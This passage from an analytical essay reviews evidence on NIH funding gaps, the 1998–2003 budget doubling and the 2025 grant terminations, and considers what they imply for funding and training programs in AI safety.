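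For people in labs with a single R01, a funding interruption raised the probability of not working in the US by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the additional people not working in the US appear to have left the country permanently. They were 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so most had probably not just moved their research abroad. The effects were larger for trainees, meaning graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate). People who kept working in the US earned 20% less than peers in continuously funded labs, with the largest losses among trainees and other non-faculty staff.

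The estimate of three people in every 100 comes from labs whose funding was only delayed. It doesn't show what happens when a funder refuses to renew a grant, which is what closed Arkose.

### Why a second grant helps

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023), an earlier study of 31 universities, examined how labs spend during a funding gap. At the lowest point, interrupted labs with one R01 spent 96% less than similar labs with on-time renewals, and their spending took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. From three months before expiry to a year after it, they spent about half as much in total. Part of the difference arises because the comparison labs can start spending up to 90 days before a new grant begins if they hear early enough. The estimates are based on only 72 late renewals.

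Labs saved mostly on staff. In the month after expiry, single-grant labs with a gap paid 87% fewer people from their NIH grants. Some of those people will have moved to teaching or to another professor's grant. But a year later, postgraduate researchers from these labs were 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant, and graduate students were 6 points less likely. A university administrator told Tham that it was easier to get emergency money for live animals than for staff, and that postdocs in this position would have to find a new job.

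Labs with several R01s kept their spending steady, although they briefly paid 22% fewer people. R01s all come from NIH, but these labs' grants ended at different times, which protected them. This suggests that an AI safety program could protect itself against late decisions by staggering its grants, which is easier than finding a second large funder. Staggering would not help if the funder lost interest.

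Tham found no clear effect on publications in a separate sample of about 22,500 renewals. Scientists may write up old results while they wait, and universities may cover part of the funding gap. A lab can also hire a replacement and recover its output while the person who left stops publishing. Counting a program's papers would therefore miss much of the harm to the people it trained.

Funders have some control over how often gaps occur. In fiscal year 1996, when the federal government shut down twice, more than 40% of the National Cancer Institute's renewals were over 30 days late. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another part of NIH, just over 10% were that late.

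### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-documented boom in research funding ran from 1998 to 2003, when Congress raised NIH's annual budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for inflation in research costs. Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015) report in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* that NIH made 47% more awards in 2003 than its 1995–1998 average and received 43% more applications, so about 30% of applications still succeeded. Biomedical PhD programs admitted 23% more students over five years.

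The number of postdocs grew faster than US universities could train new PhDs, because many postdocs had earned their doctorates abroad. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* notes that permanent faculty jobs did not increase to match. These jobs were scarce even before the boom. Among people who started prestigious NIH postdoctoral fellowships in 1992–1994, only 27% were in tenured or tenure-track jobs eight years later.

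The extra money did less for research than its supporters had hoped. Hur and colleagues found that postdocs stayed in temporary positions longer, with no significant overall change in how much they published, although permanent residents from abroad did publish more. The survey data seem to cover only people with US doctorates, so the study probably misses many of the new arrivals. But Freeman and Van Reenen also report, in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), that US biomedical publications kept rising steadily without speeding up much.

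Then the budget stopped growing. By 2007, NIH's spending was 6.6% below its 2004 level when adjusted for general inflation, and 10.9% below when adjusted for research costs. Between 2003 and 2006, NIH kept the size of its grants steady and made 20% fewer new awards. Researchers applied more often, since a lab head who might have to close the lab will reapply even when the odds are poor. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals per award.

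Success rates per application therefore exaggerate the increase in people competing, so counting applicants is a better measure. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports about 60,000 applicants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015, while the number who won a grant stayed at about 27,500. The share of applicants with at least one award fell from about 46% to 31%. The doubling was not the only reason, because the 2008 recession and the 2013 federal budget cuts also happened between 2003 and 2015.

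*Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) argues that the root of the problem was a belief that growth would never end. Graduate students and postdocs do most of the lab work, so a successful professor trains many more scientists than are needed as replacements. Universities had also hired faculty whose salaries depended on grants. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum pointed out that worse job prospects should normally reduce applications to graduate school. This didn't happen in biomedicine, partly because US prospects still looked good to people from abroad and partly because the work was so appealing.

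Much of the harm fell on young researchers, but the doubling doesn't explain all their difficulties. The share of NIH grants going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen regard this decline as a longer trend that the extra money failed to reverse.

They suggest adding a little to each grant in good years and requiring universities to save the extra money to support researchers in bad years. A training program that saved a tenth of its budget each year for five years would have about six months' spending in reserve. MATS did the opposite in 2023, which makes sense if the extra scholars are very good and the next shortage is far away.

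### Why competition rises when growth stops

The number of people a field can hire each year depends mostly on its growth rate and much less on its size. In a hypothetical field with 1,000 funded jobs, a tenth of the people in those jobs leave each year. During a three-year boom, funders add 200 jobs a year.

| Year | Jobs at start | Openings from departures | New jobs | Total openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
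| Before the boom | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First boom year | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Second boom year | 1,200 | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Third boom year | 1,400 | 140 | 200 | 340 |
| After the boom | 1,600 | 160 | 0 | 160 |

Suppose training programs grow just enough to produce one graduate for each opening until the boom ends. The next year they still produce 340 graduates, because they had already admitted those people, but there are only 160 openings. More than twice as many people now compete for each opening, even though the field has 60% more jobs than before the boom and no funder has cut anything. If funders did cut a tenth of the jobs, there would be no openings.

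Shrinking the programs afterwards doesn't clear the queue quickly. If the programs immediately cut back to 160 graduates a year, the 180 people left over would still be looking, so 340 people would again compete for 160 openings. The queue shrinks only if some people give up or the programs train fewer people than there are openings.

### The cuts of 2025

In 2025, NIH withdrew money it had already awarded, so these cuts resemble the FTX collapse more than a late renewal. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH terminated 2,291 active grants worth $2.45 billion. NIH froze another 1,534. Fierce Biotech's *NIH grant cuts hit women, early-career scientists the hardest* (2026) reports that most of the terminated grants belonged to tenured professors, but graduate students, postdocs and assistant professors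 held 630 of them. Oliveira and colleagues consider these early-career researchers among the most vulnerable because they typically rely on a single grant.

Some of the terminations affected students' own fellowships. In *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*, Jaramillo and Harkness (2026) counted 405 doctoral fellowships that NIH had terminated or frozen. By November 2025, 183 of them were still terminated and 186 had possibly been restored, mostly after court rulings. Even students who got their grants back described delays and confusion about when the money would come.

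NIH said it made many of the terminations because it no longer wanted to support diversity programs. But Jaramillo and Harkness read the project summaries and found that 323 of the 405 students were studying other subjects, such as obesity, Alzheimer's disease or immune function. Many held a version of the fellowship meant for underrepresented groups, which differed from the general one only in who could apply. As with FTX's grantees, whether they kept their funding had little to do with the quality of their research.

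NIH also made fewer new awards. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) reports 12,588 grants in 2025, compared with a yearly average of 16,099 over the previous decade, and 24% fewer R01s than expected. Total spending can stay level despite such a drop. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) found that medical physicists received about as much NIH money in fiscal 2025 as in 2024, but that more of it went to extending existing projects, which would have made the year much worse for newcomers looking for a first grant.

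Trainees who lost grants also had fewer university jobs to move to. The University of Pennsylvania announced a hiring freeze on 10 March 2025, and the University of California had frozen new faculty and staff searches by 19 March, according to *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*.

The evidence on careers so far consists mainly of surveys. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), 43.2% of respondents said that delays to NASA's yearly call for research proposals had affected their careers, and 93.6% were worried about their future in science. Worried people are probably overrepresented among the respondents, and many of them will stay in science. Repeating Tham and colleagues' analysis for this group will require several years of tax records.

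### How much of this applies to AI safety

In AI safety, the people most like the lab staff in these studies are those who depend on successive grants, including independent researchers, organizers of small programs, and fellows who need outside money to continue after a program. Participants in a twelve-week fellowship are less exposed to funding interruptions once it has started, because the organizers usually have the money by then.

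An engineer who leaves AI safety for an ordinary technology job, however, may earn far more than a fellowship paid, so the 20% loss of earnings probably overstates what such a person usually loses. That figure may be about right, or too low, for people in governance or philosophy, people in countries with few technology jobs, and anyone whose visa depends on a position.

Good job alternatives probably make an interruption more harmful to the field, because an engineer with a better-paid offer has less reason to wait for a grant than a postdoc who can't easily find other work. Tham and colleagues' main result also counts anyone with a US job as employed, so an AI safety researcher who moved to an advertising company would not appear as a loss. The 3-point figure therefore probably underestimates how many people an interruption would drive out of AI safety. Some might come back when funding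 recovered, since engineering skills stay useful, but nobody has measured how many do.

An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect in AI safety's own data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7.5% to 10.5%, a study would need about 1,400 people with interrupted funding and 1,400 without. The whole field had only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. So the lack of visible damage in alumni surveys is very weak evidence that stop-start funding is harmless.

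Delays also affect short programs differently. Thirty days is under 2% of a five-year grant, and a lab can resume its experiments afterwards. The same delay is more than a third of a twelve-week fellowship and can lead organizers to cancel the cohort. Most programs also lack a university that could pay people for a while or give them teaching work. But a participant in a cancelled fellowship usually loses months, whereas a postdoc who has to leave research may lose the benefit of ten years' training.

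Short training should also let AI safety recover from overexpansion faster than biomedicine did. A doctorate and a postdoc can take a decade, so universities were still producing scientists recruited during the boom long after it had ended. A fellowship program can admit fewer people within a year. But programs can expand just as quickly, and AI safety has been growing by about 40% a year. With the 10% departure rate from the example, a field of 1,100 people growing that fast would have 550 openings in a year. If growth then stopped, there would be about 154 openings the next year, a fall of 72%, even though the field would not have shrunk.

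Companies could hire some of the surplus researchers, as Anthropic already does with its fellows. Biomedical researchers could look for jobs in the pharmaceutical industry, but Alberts and colleagues note that it was shrinking or slowing at the same time as universities and government. AI companies may be no more reliable, since a fall in AI share prices could reduce both donations and hiring by those companies.
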